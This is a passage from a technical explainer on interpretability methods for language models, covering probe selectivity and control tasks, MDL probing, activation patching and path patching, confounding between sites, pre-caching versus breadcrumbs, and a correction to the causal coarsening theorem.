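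Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and a probe can use word identity to guess the part of speech even if the layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

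### How powerful should a probe be?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, and any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(A; Z) ≥ H(Z) − the probe's average loss

The loss is the same average of −log₂ probabilities as above, so a better probe raises the bound towards the true value. On this view, learning a task is the same as extracting information about it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, because the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

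Their own argument limits what such an estimate can show. They assume that no two sentences give the same activations, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for left-to-right transformers. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model.

Their experiments had the opposite problem, because real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They estimated that BERT's activations contained more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and slightly less in the other six. The activations can't actually contain less, because BERT's activation for a word determines the word and therefore its fastText vector.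 They attribute the low estimates to finite training data, and conclude that future work should find a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) responded to this dispute by arguing that the two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the representations, are equivalent ways to correct a probe's score.

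Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
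2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length, which is smaller when the probe needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy.

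For ELMo's embedding layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, an MLP probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. The description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

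Much of the dispute arises because researchers measure different things. If every prompt has a different activation, we know in advance how much information the activation contains, and a probing experiment can only show how easily a given kind of probe extracts it. This is a reason to report which probe was used and how much data it needed, but it doesn't show that any one probe is correct. A linear probe is reasonable if the parts of the network that read the activation start with linear operations, as attention heads and MLPs do. But both then apply nonlinear operations, so the network may also use information that a linear probe misses.

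Researchers still don't agree on whether to use linear or nonlinear probes, so Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) report both linear and MLP probes in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. The probes predicted which of four moves GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was inclined to make next in a grid maze. At random positions in the model's reasoning, the linear probe scored 65.5% and the MLP 72.1%. At positions where a separate readout gave the most weight to direction words, they scored 80.0% and 86.0%. Choosing those positions raised the scores by about 14 points, more than the 6 to 7 points gained by using an MLP instead of a linear probe.

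### A control task that gave the wrong verdict

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which this fails. Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a prefix, a set of vectors that GPT-2 processes before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself would answer with the right label. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

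| Probe | Trained: part of speech (%) | Trained: random labels (%) | Random weights: part of speech (%) | Random weights: random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Judged by the control task, prompting looks like the worst of the three, because it learned 74.48% of the random labels. But on the network with random weights, it barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common part of speech. It seems able to learn very little without a trained model.

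Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. All three methods did much worse on the same random labels when the network's weights were also random. They suggest that a trained prefix acts like an adapter, a small addition that changes a model's computation at each layer. It can redirect a trained model's existing abilities towards a new task, but a model with random weights has no useful abilities to redirect.

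This also means that prompting measures something different. The prefix changes the activations but not the weights, so a high score shows what someone can get the model to report, whereas an ordinary probe shows what can be decoded from the activations the model computes without the prefix.

### What random labels can and can't rule out

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded just by memorising a label for each word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, checked for this with a control task for parts of speech in six languages. Selectivity was positive in every layer of seven models for all the languages except Igbo, and tended to be highest in the middle and later layers. Random labels per word make no sense for classifying news articles by topic, so for that task they compared the models with an untrained network instead.

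Some recent controls use random labels in a way that can't detect memorisation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes models that combine images and text for their answers to multiple-choice questions. Its control assigns each question a random letter. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control by more than 25 percentage points at the position where the model answers, and by less than 10 at an intermediate position. But nothing in the training questions helps predict a random letter for a new question, so the control should score about 25% whatever the probe's capacity. Selectivity then measures little more than accuracy above chance. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because words from the training set recur in the test set.

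As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. For parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s), the control probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This is good evidence against a fault in the testing procedure, such as test labels leaking into training.

No version of the control shows which feature the probe relies on when several features correlate with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, and it scored 100%. Each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark instead. After they removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number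 of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues infer that format accounts for the whole result. However, benchmark and reasoning type matched exactly in their data, so removing one removes every linear trace of the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented types of reasoning. The data therefore can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers need examples of the same type of reasoning in different formats.

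Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and casual chats, which also differ in format. To vary format separately, she added casual prompts from a dialogue dataset to represent evaluation, and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions to represent ordinary use. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that a linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

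| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation | Casual use | Use rewritten as benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual use | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data had learned to recognise the format. When the training data included all four kinds of prompt, format no longer predicted the label, and the same kind of probe at the same layer grouped the prompts very differently.

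Devbunova concludes that the new probe had learned the difference between evaluation and use, but it may instead have learned to recognise a single collection of chatbot conversations. All the prompts labelled as use came from that collection, and none of those labelled as evaluation did. The probe also classified all the prompts she tried from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, even though benchmark prompts are evaluations.

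*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as real use, so a probe can't separate the two versions by topic. In five of six models, the probe worked best in the middle to late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, a probe that read only the last token performed near chance in all but the first few layers, which prompted a second measurement that averaged over all tokens. A failure like this shows only that one kind of probe didn't work at one position.

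Even a probe that has learned exactly the intended property doesn't show that the model uses it. A control task changes the labels and refits the probe but leaves the network's computation unchanged, so the result would be the same even if no later layer used the activation. In wiring 1 of the small network, for example, a probe succeeds on a copy of *u* that the network doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activation, either by patching it or by erasing the property, which a later section covers.

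## How can an activation predict the output without affecting it?

On an ordinary run, the prompt determines both the activation *a* at the chosen site and *r*, the rest of the network's state at that depth. *r* consists of every other number that later layers can still use. If the site is the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 20, *r* is the residual streams at all the other positions after layer 20. In a causal diagram, the prompt has arrows to *a* and *r*, and each of these has an arrow to the output. No arrow joins *a* and *r*, because the network computes neither from the other, but they are still correlated because both depend on the prompt.

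Putting *r* in place of the hidden events in the example of the bars gives

P(T | A = *a*) = Σ P(T | *a*, *r*) × P(*r* | *a*)

P(T | do(A = *a*)) = Σ P(T | *a*, *r*) × P(*r*)

where each sum runs over all values of *r*. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the gap between seeing and setting:

gap = Σ P(T | *a*, *r*) × [P(*r* | *a*) − P(*r*)]

Since *a* and *r* together determine the output, P(T | *a*, *r*) is always 0 or 1. The gap is zero if *a* carries no information about *r*, or if the output doesn't depend on *r*. Otherwise there is usually a gap, which statisticians attribute to confounding. Much of *r* may not affect the output, and that part can be ignored. Chalupka and colleagues likewise count a hidden event as a confounder only if it influences both the image and the response.

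Suppose that half of a set of prompts concern landmarks in Paris and half concern landmarks in Rome, and that the model always answers correctly. The site is the last token of the landmark's name, after the final layer. Every prompt that produces the Eiffel Tower activation leads to "Paris", so P("Paris" | *a*) = 1. But a patch after the final layer can't affect the final position, so the patched output depends only on *r*. Since *r* comes from a Paris prompt half the time, P("Paris" | do(*a*)) = 0.5. For the Colosseum activation, these probabilities are 0 and 0.5. The two activations are therefore in different groups in the observational partition but in the same group in the causal partition.

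### Routes around the site

At a single position, the residual stream itself can be the bypass. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, as an example:

A = *x* + *f*₀(*x*)

output = A + *f*₁(A)

If the site is the output of *f*₁, patching it doesn't stop A from reaching the network's output by addition. Suppose A already favours "Paris" strongly and *f*₁ adds a little more in the same direction. A probe may predict the city perfectly from the output of *f*₁, yet a patch there changes only the small addition. A site that covers only a few directions of the stream has the same problem, because the remaining directions may hold the same information.

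The second kind of bypass is through other positions. Attention in an earlier layer may have already copied the information from the site's position to others, so the patch comes too late. Or the other positions may have obtained the information independently from the same words, so the site was never on the route to the output.

Both situations occur when large models write rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and let them write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, these probes did much better than probes at the first token of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a run with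 a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect at any layer, whereas replacing the activation at "fright" switched the second line to the new rhyme. The activation at the line break predicts the rhyme in these models, but later positions take the rhyme from "fright".

In Gemma-3-27B, patching "fright" worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it gave 63% of the second lines the new rhyme. By then attention had copied the rhyme to the line break, so a patch at "fright" came too late. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the shift from one position to the other appeared in all five pairs.

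### Following a fact through the layers

Researchers have traced the recall of facts in more detail than almost any other behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they compared three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answered "Seattle", and they saved all its activations.
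2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but set one activation back to its clean value.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring the prompt's last token in the final layers also had a strong effect, as expected.

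At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while keeping the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers but left most of the effect of restoring higher ones. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the last token.

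Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the copying step by preventing the last position from attending to chosen words. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards. Information blocked in one layer might already have crossed in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by blocking nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

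They also applied the unembedding to the activation at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. The share kept rising through the layers, to nearly 50%. By this measure, the subject's position is most informative near the top of the network, although the answer depends on what attention extracts from it in lower layers. But the measure counts any related word. The answer itself ranked only about 1,000th at the subject's position in the layers where attention extracted it.

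Later work finds the same overall route in other models, though the details differ. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. It again finds an early site at the subject's last token and a late one at the answer, although recall is more spread out. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models.

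Current models can finish the processing they need on a subject in early layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested each model on 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the subject's activation after a given layer by copying it into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the answer, here "German". The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Later layers can still read the frozen activation through attention, so these averages don't measure when the subject's information moves to other tokens.

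To study when information leaves the subject's position, Hochman and colleagues first found a small set of layers that was enough to produce each answer. They then gave a layer in the set an activation from another subject, but restored what that layer passed upwards at the subject's position, so only the information that attention carried from there to later positions changed. In 50.1% of the sets in Llama and 63.8% of those in Qwen, at least one layer had to send the right information to later positions. About 15% of all sets needed this in the first layer, before the model should have worked out the answer. Attention can therefore begin to carry useful information away from the subject long before a patch in the middle layers.

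For about 80% of the prompts, the search also found a second, deeper set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use these layers for this purpose in ordinary runs.

### Why adjusting for the rest of the state fails

Medical researchers often deal with confounding by recording the confounder and comparing cases in which it is the same. In the notation above, they estimate P(T | *a*, *r*) from cases in which *a* and *r* occurred together, then average the results, weighted by P(*r*). This method seems ideal for a network, because a researcher can record all of *r*, leaving no hidden events.

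But it also requires overlap, which means that each *r* must occur with both of the activations being compared. If a hospital gives a drug to all of its severe cases and none of its mild ones, its records can't show what the drug would do in a mild case. In a network, *a* and *r* are both functions of the prompt, so if each prompt has its own activation, each *a* occurs with exactly one *r*.

With 1,000 such prompts there are 1,000,000 pairs of *a* and *r*, and ordinary runs show the output for only 1,000 of them. More data makes this worse. Ten times as many prompts give ten times as many observed outputs but a hundred times as many pairs, so the observed share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. (In the earlier table for wiring 3, the ordinary runs are the four bold entries out of sixteen.)

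Adjusting for a summary of *r*, such as the language of the prompt, restores some overlap, because prompts in French come with many different activations. But the summary must include everything in *r* that affects the output. In the landmark example, that includes the city, and no prompt about Paris has the Colosseum activation. A regression would still estimate the output for the missing pairs from its assumed formula, whereas patching gets the output by running the network.

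Overlap is less of a problem at the embeddings, before the first layer. Replacing one token's embedding has the same effect as editing the prompt, and the edited prompt may well occur in ordinary text. Deeper in the network, the other positions have already attended to the original token, so the patched state rarely matches one that an ordinary prompt would produce.

### Sites without a bypass

Whether a bypass exists depends on how much of the network the site covers:

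| Site | What can reach the next-token scores around it |
|---|---|
| Output of one attention head or MLP | the residual stream at the same position, other components and other positions |
| A few directions of the residual stream at one position | the other directions there, and other positions |
| Whole residual stream at one position, middle layer | other positions |
| Whole residual stream at all positions, any layer | nothing |
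| Whole residual stream at the last position, after the last layer | nothing |

In the last two rows, the output is a function of *a* alone. Call it *g*(*a*). Both averages then reduce to *g*(*a*), because *r* has dropped out of them:

P(T | A = *a*) = P(T | do(A = *a*)) = *g*(*a*)

The observational and causal partitions therefore group the activations that ordinarily occur in the same way. An activation that no prompt produces can be grouped only in the causal partition, because there are no ordinary runs from which to calculate P(T | A = *a*).

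This agreement has limited use. A patch that replaces the residual stream at all positions just continues the source run, so its result is known in advance and doesn't help locate anything. The final state at the last position determines only the next token. If the model writes more, the new positions attend to earlier layers at all the old positions, which again lets information bypass that final state. In designs where later layers directly read the outputs of several earlier ones, even patching a whole layer may not block every route.

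The partitions can also agree when there is a bypass, as in wiring 2 of the small network, where the second route carried nothing the output needed.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

An ordinary patch changes the input of everything that reads the site, so it measures the site's total effect. Path patching sends the replacement along chosen routes only. In the two-layer network above, for example, let *f*₀(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*₁(A) = A². With *x* = 1, *f*₀ gives 2, A is 3, and the output is 3 + 9 = 12. Replacing the 2 with 0, its value for *x* = 0, has these results:

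| Route that receives the replacement | A in the final sum | A as input to *f*₁ | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Both (ordinary patching) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Direct route only | 1 | 3 | 10 | −2 |
| Route through *f*₁ only | 3 | 1 | 4 | −8 |

The two partial effects add up to the total here because the last step is a sum. They might not if a later nonlinear step combines the routes.

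In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. They replaced each head's output with its output on a version with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the next-token scores through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Replacing the output of any of three heads greatly lowered the logit difference in favour of the right name, and replacing either of two others raised it.

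Wang and colleagues applied the same test one step further back, patching the paths from earlier heads into the three helpful heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four earlier heads had a large effect on these queries, steering the three heads' attention away from the repeated name. An ordinary patch of one of these four would have combined this effect with all of that head's other effects.

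Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They copy the shared parts of the network's computation until each path has its own copy of the input, then set some copies to the original prompt and the others to a different one. They can then test whether only certain paths matter by replacing the activations along all the others.

They applied it to induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" continues a later "N" with "athan". A standard explanation for a two-layer model needs only two heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. Keeping only the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the model's induction heads. The model also relied on paths from the relevant tokens through the other first-layer heads, and adding these raised the figure to 48.6%.

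Ma and Rui used path patching to check how Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. They replaced the activation at the rhyme word, recorded what five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 then output at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an unaltered run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of the second lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole residual stream at the line break.

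### Were these activations computed for later tokens?

A probe can often predict tokens well beyond the next one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why an activation might contain this information. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this also happens to be useful later.

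In ordinary training, a prediction error at a later position also adjusts what the model computes at the earlier positions it attends to. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, a method they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still read earlier positions, but nothing trains it to pre-cache, or prepare information at those positions for later use. Any loss in performance compared with ordinary training therefore measures the value of pre-caching.

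They first built a task in which preparing for later steps helps. At each step the model receives a random number *x*. It must sometimes return *x* and sometimes the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers, so each sine is useless when *x* arrives but may be needed later. With the sum required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the error of 1.26 from always answering zero. Probing showed that the ordinary model computed the sine of each number as it arrived.

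On natural text, the difference was small. These are the prediction losses for models with GPT-2's smallest architecture:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of this, or 94%. Most of what a model of this size gains from earlier positions therefore doesn't depend on computation done there specifically for later ones. The myopic model's shortfall was greater at larger model sizes, up to the largest tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

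Breadcrumbs can still affect the output. If a later position uses one, patching it will change a later token, regardless of why the model computed it. Myopic training therefore helps explain why an activation contains information about later tokens, but not whether the model uses that information.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives a third reason. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns to compute because it helps at some positions may also appear at positions where it doesn't. In the paper's experiments on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and texts, but the result shows that a small model can depend heavily on pre-caching.

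Rofin and colleagues compared the features that predict later tokens in Gemma 2 2B with those that affect them. The features are directions in activation space identified by a separate network. They removed features individually and measured how much this changed the model's predictions at later positions, relative to the change in its next-token prediction. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features with relatively large effects on later positions tended to contribute less to these maps. They take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs, not planning, make later tokens predictable.

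How far ahead the information extends depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's computation before its first output token is informative mainly about the next few tokens when the sequences follow a grammar, but about much later tokens as well when the model has to find a path.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that prediction alone should never count as planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. They say a model plans only if it internally represents a future word, and that representation causes it both to write the word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

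Hanna and Ameisen tested models on "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if "accountant" is to follow. In Qwen-3 models, removing the features for the planned word lowered the probability of "an". The effect was much weaker when they held all other features fixed, so the planned word's features affect the article largely through intermediate features that favour "a" or "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

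## What does the causal coarsening theorem prove?

Confounding can put activations that have the same effect into different observational groups, as happened with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations after the final layer. But according to the causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues, activations that predict the same output almost always have the same effect on it. The causal partition is therefore coarser than the observational one. ("Coarser" includes the case where the two are identical.) For the images of bars, merging the four observational groups in pairs gives the two causal groups.

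If the theorem applies, a researcher can run fewer experiments by sorting activations by what they predict, measuring the effect of one activation from each group, and assuming that the rest of the group has the same effect. But the original version of the theorem is false, and the corrected version supports this shortcut only with a further assumption. A later section covers an algorithm built on the shortcut.

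### What "almost always" means

The theorem concerns systems with an activation A, a hidden event *h* that may influence both the activation and the output, and an output T. Three sets of probabilities describe such a system completely:

- α(*h*, *a*) = P(T = 1 | *h*, *a*), the chance of the output given the hidden event and the activation
- β(*h*, *a*) = P(A = *a* | *h*), the chance of the activation given the hidden event
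- γ(*h*) = P(*h*), the chance of the hidden event

Describing a system with two possible activations and a hidden event that is either 0 or 1 takes seven numbers: four α's, two β's (the chance of the second activation is one minus that of the first) and one γ. Each system is therefore a point in a seven-dimensional space. "Almost all" systems means all except a set of measure zero (no volume in that space), like the set of weights that make two prompts collide.

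A set of measure zero can still have members, and Chalupka and colleagues constructed examples in which the causal partition is not coarser. They had to adjust the probabilities carefully to do so.

Researchers who infer causes from correlations often rely on a similar argument when they assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because separate effects happen to cancel. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by another. If the two effects are exactly equal, the data show no relation between the drug and blood pressure. In 1995, Christopher Meek proved that almost all distributions compatible with a given causal graph are faithful, and Chalupka and colleagues extended his proof method.

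### A counterexample to the original version

The original theorem fixes the observational partition. Among all systems that share a given observational partition, it claims, almost all have a causal partition that is coarser. The following system, in which *h* is 1 half of the time, is an exception:

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| P(*h* = 1), given the activation | 0.8 | 0.4 |
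| P(T = 1) if *h* = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| P(T = 1) if *h* = 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| P(T = 1) when the activation occurs naturally | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60 |
| P(T = 1) when an experimenter sets the activation | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 |

For any value of *h*, the probability of the output is 0.2 higher with the second activation than with the first. But the first activation usually occurs together with *h* = 1, which also makes the output more likely. In ordinary observation these two effects cancel, so the output is equally likely with either activation. If an experimenter sets the activation independently of *h*, the first activation no longer tends to occur with *h* = 1, and the 0.2 difference appears.

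One exception can't refute a claim about almost all systems, but there are many more near this one. For example, if 0.7 is raised to 0.71 and 0.9 to 0.92, the predictions still match, at 0.608, and the effects still differ, at 0.455 and 0.66. Requiring the two predictions to match imposes one equation on the seven numbers, which leaves six of them free. Requiring the effects to match as well leaves only five. So among systems in which the two activations predict the same output, those in which they also have the same effect are the ones with measure zero.

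The original theorem is therefore backwards whenever two activations share an observational group. If none do, the theorem is trivially true, because every partition is coarser than one that puts each activation in its own group.

The mistake comes late in the proof. Chalupka and colleagues first prove a simpler result, that violations have measure zero among all systems. This is correct, because a violation requires two activations with exactly equal predictions, and a randomly chosen system has no such pair. They then consider only systems with a given observational partition, and state that the rest of the proof is similar to the first part. But in these systems, any two activations in the same group have equal predictions by definition. A violation then requires only that two such activations have different effects, which happens in almost every system with that partition.

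In his thesis, Chalupka corrects the theorem and thanks the philosopher Jiji Zhang for pointing out the error. He writes that without Zhang's review, the main theorem of the thesis would probably still be wrong.

### The corrected version

The corrected theorem fixes two other partitions. One is the causal partition. The other is the confounding partition, which puts activations *a* and *a*′ in the same group if

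P(A = *a* | *h*) = P(A = *a*′ | *h*) for every value of *h*.

In the example of the bars, two images that contain only a vertical bar, and differ only in where it is, belong to the same confounding group because the hidden events make both equally likely. (In the statement of the theorem, the thesis mistakenly prints the symbol for the observational partition here. Its definitions and proof use the right one, as does the restatement in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*.)

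The theorem proves that, among all systems with a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, the causal partition is coarser than the observational one except in a set of measure zero. States that differ in their effects therefore almost always differ in what they predict. According to Eberhardt, the theorem requires variables with finitely many values, no causal feedback, and a technical assumption about the confounding.

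The proof goes as follows:

1. Fix all the α's and β's, and let only the γ's vary. The β's determine the confounding partition directly.
2. Show that the α's determine the causal partition for almost all γ's. If two activations have different α's, their effects are equal only when Σ γ(*h*) × [α(*h*, *a*) − α(*h*, *a*′)] = 0. This is a linear equation in the γ's, and it holds only on a set of measure zero. In wiring 3 of the small network, for instance, the effects of the two values of *v* cancelled only when *u* was 1 on exactly half of the prompts.
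3. Take any two activations with different effects. They violate the theorem only if their predictions are equal. Writing out both predictions and multiplying by the denominators turns this condition into a polynomial equation in the γ's:

   Σ γ(*k*) γ(*l*) × [β(*k*, *a*′) β(*l*, *a*) α(*l*, *a*) − β(*k*, *a*) β(*l*, *a*′) α(*l*, *a*′)] = 0

   where the sum runs over all pairs *k*, *l* of values of the hidden event.
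4. Show that this polynomial is not zero for every choice of γ's. By a lemma that Okamoto proved in 1973, it is then zero only on a set of measure zero.
5. Repeat this for every pair of activations. There are finitely many pairs, so the violations still have measure zero together. Integrating over the α's and β's then extends the result to all systems with the two given partitions.

For step 4, Chalupka starts with equal γ's and moves a little probability from one value of the hidden event to another. There is also a shorter argument. Since the two activations have different effects, their α's must differ for at least one value of *h*. Give that value probability 1, and the polynomial reduces to

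β(*h*, *a*) × β(*h*, *a*′) × [α(*h*, *a*) − α(*h*, *a*′)].

This is nonzero as long as both activations can occur with that *h*. This is the previous section's overlap condition, which networks generally do not meet.

The counterexample shows the polynomial at work. In that system, the first activation occurs with probability 0.1 when *h* is 0 and 0.4 when *h* is 1. Keep these β's and the α's from the table, and write *g* for the probability that *h* is 1. The predictions are then equal only if

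22*g*² − 17*g* + 3 = 0,

which has two solutions, *g* = 1/2 and *g* = 3/11. At *g* = 0.6, for instance, the predictions are about 0.63 and 0.65. The effects differ by 0.2 at every value of *g*. The same system is therefore typical of those in which the two predictions match, and exceptional among those in which the two effects differ.

If the causal partition puts several activations in one group, their α's must be equal (apart from the cancellations in step 2). Systems with equal α's have zero volume in the space of all systems, so any set of them has measure zero, including the set of violations. The integration in step 5 is therefore informative only if it measures volume within the smaller space of systems with these equalities, where each group's shared α's count once. The result for fixed α's and β's doesn't have this problem.

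When the causal partition is coarser, two labels capture everything an activation predicts about the output: its causal group, and its observational group within that causal group. Chalupka calls the second label the spurious correlate and proves that no variable with lower entropy can give the same predictive information. For the images, the first label is whether there is a horizontal bar and the second is whether there is a vertical one.

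### Coincidence as an assumption

The corrected theorem holds the causal partition fixed, but a researcher who finds that two activations predict the same output doesn't know that partition. The predictions may match because the activations have the same α's and β's and differ only in details that don't matter. Or they may match because the α's and β's differ but happen to balance, as in the counterexample.

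Volume alone gives no reason to prefer the first explanation. If the hidden event is 0 or 1 and there are at least three activations, the first explanation requires four equations to hold, two for the α's and two for the β's, while a balance requires only one. Both kinds of system have measure zero among all systems, but the balanced ones form the larger set.

Chalupka concedes that his notion of coincidence is "not measure-theoretic in the standard sense", because a standard analysis gives equal parameters no more measure than parameters that happen to satisfy some other equation. He instead assumes from the start that nature contains causal macrovariables, features such as "contains a horizontal bar" that give many different images the same effect. If a neuron responds to horizontal bars wherever they are, moving the bar leaves every α unchanged. These equalities all have a common reason,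 which an exact balance between unequal numbers would lack.

This assumption is sensible in many sciences, but most of the theorem's result follows from it. If two activations have the same α's, the formula for setting implies that their effects are equal, without the theorem.

David Kinney and David Watson point out in a footnote to *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that such results matter only to someone who accepts volume in the space of systems (formally, Lebesgue measure) as a guide to how probable different systems are. Some systems are designed to produce an exact balance. A thermostat turns up the heating as the weather gets colder, so a good one keeps the indoor temperature nearly independent of the outdoor temperature, even though the weather affects the house. Training also doesn't choose a network's weights at random, so a balance that would be unlikely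 in a random system might still be common in a trained one.

### Many possible outputs, and continuous ones

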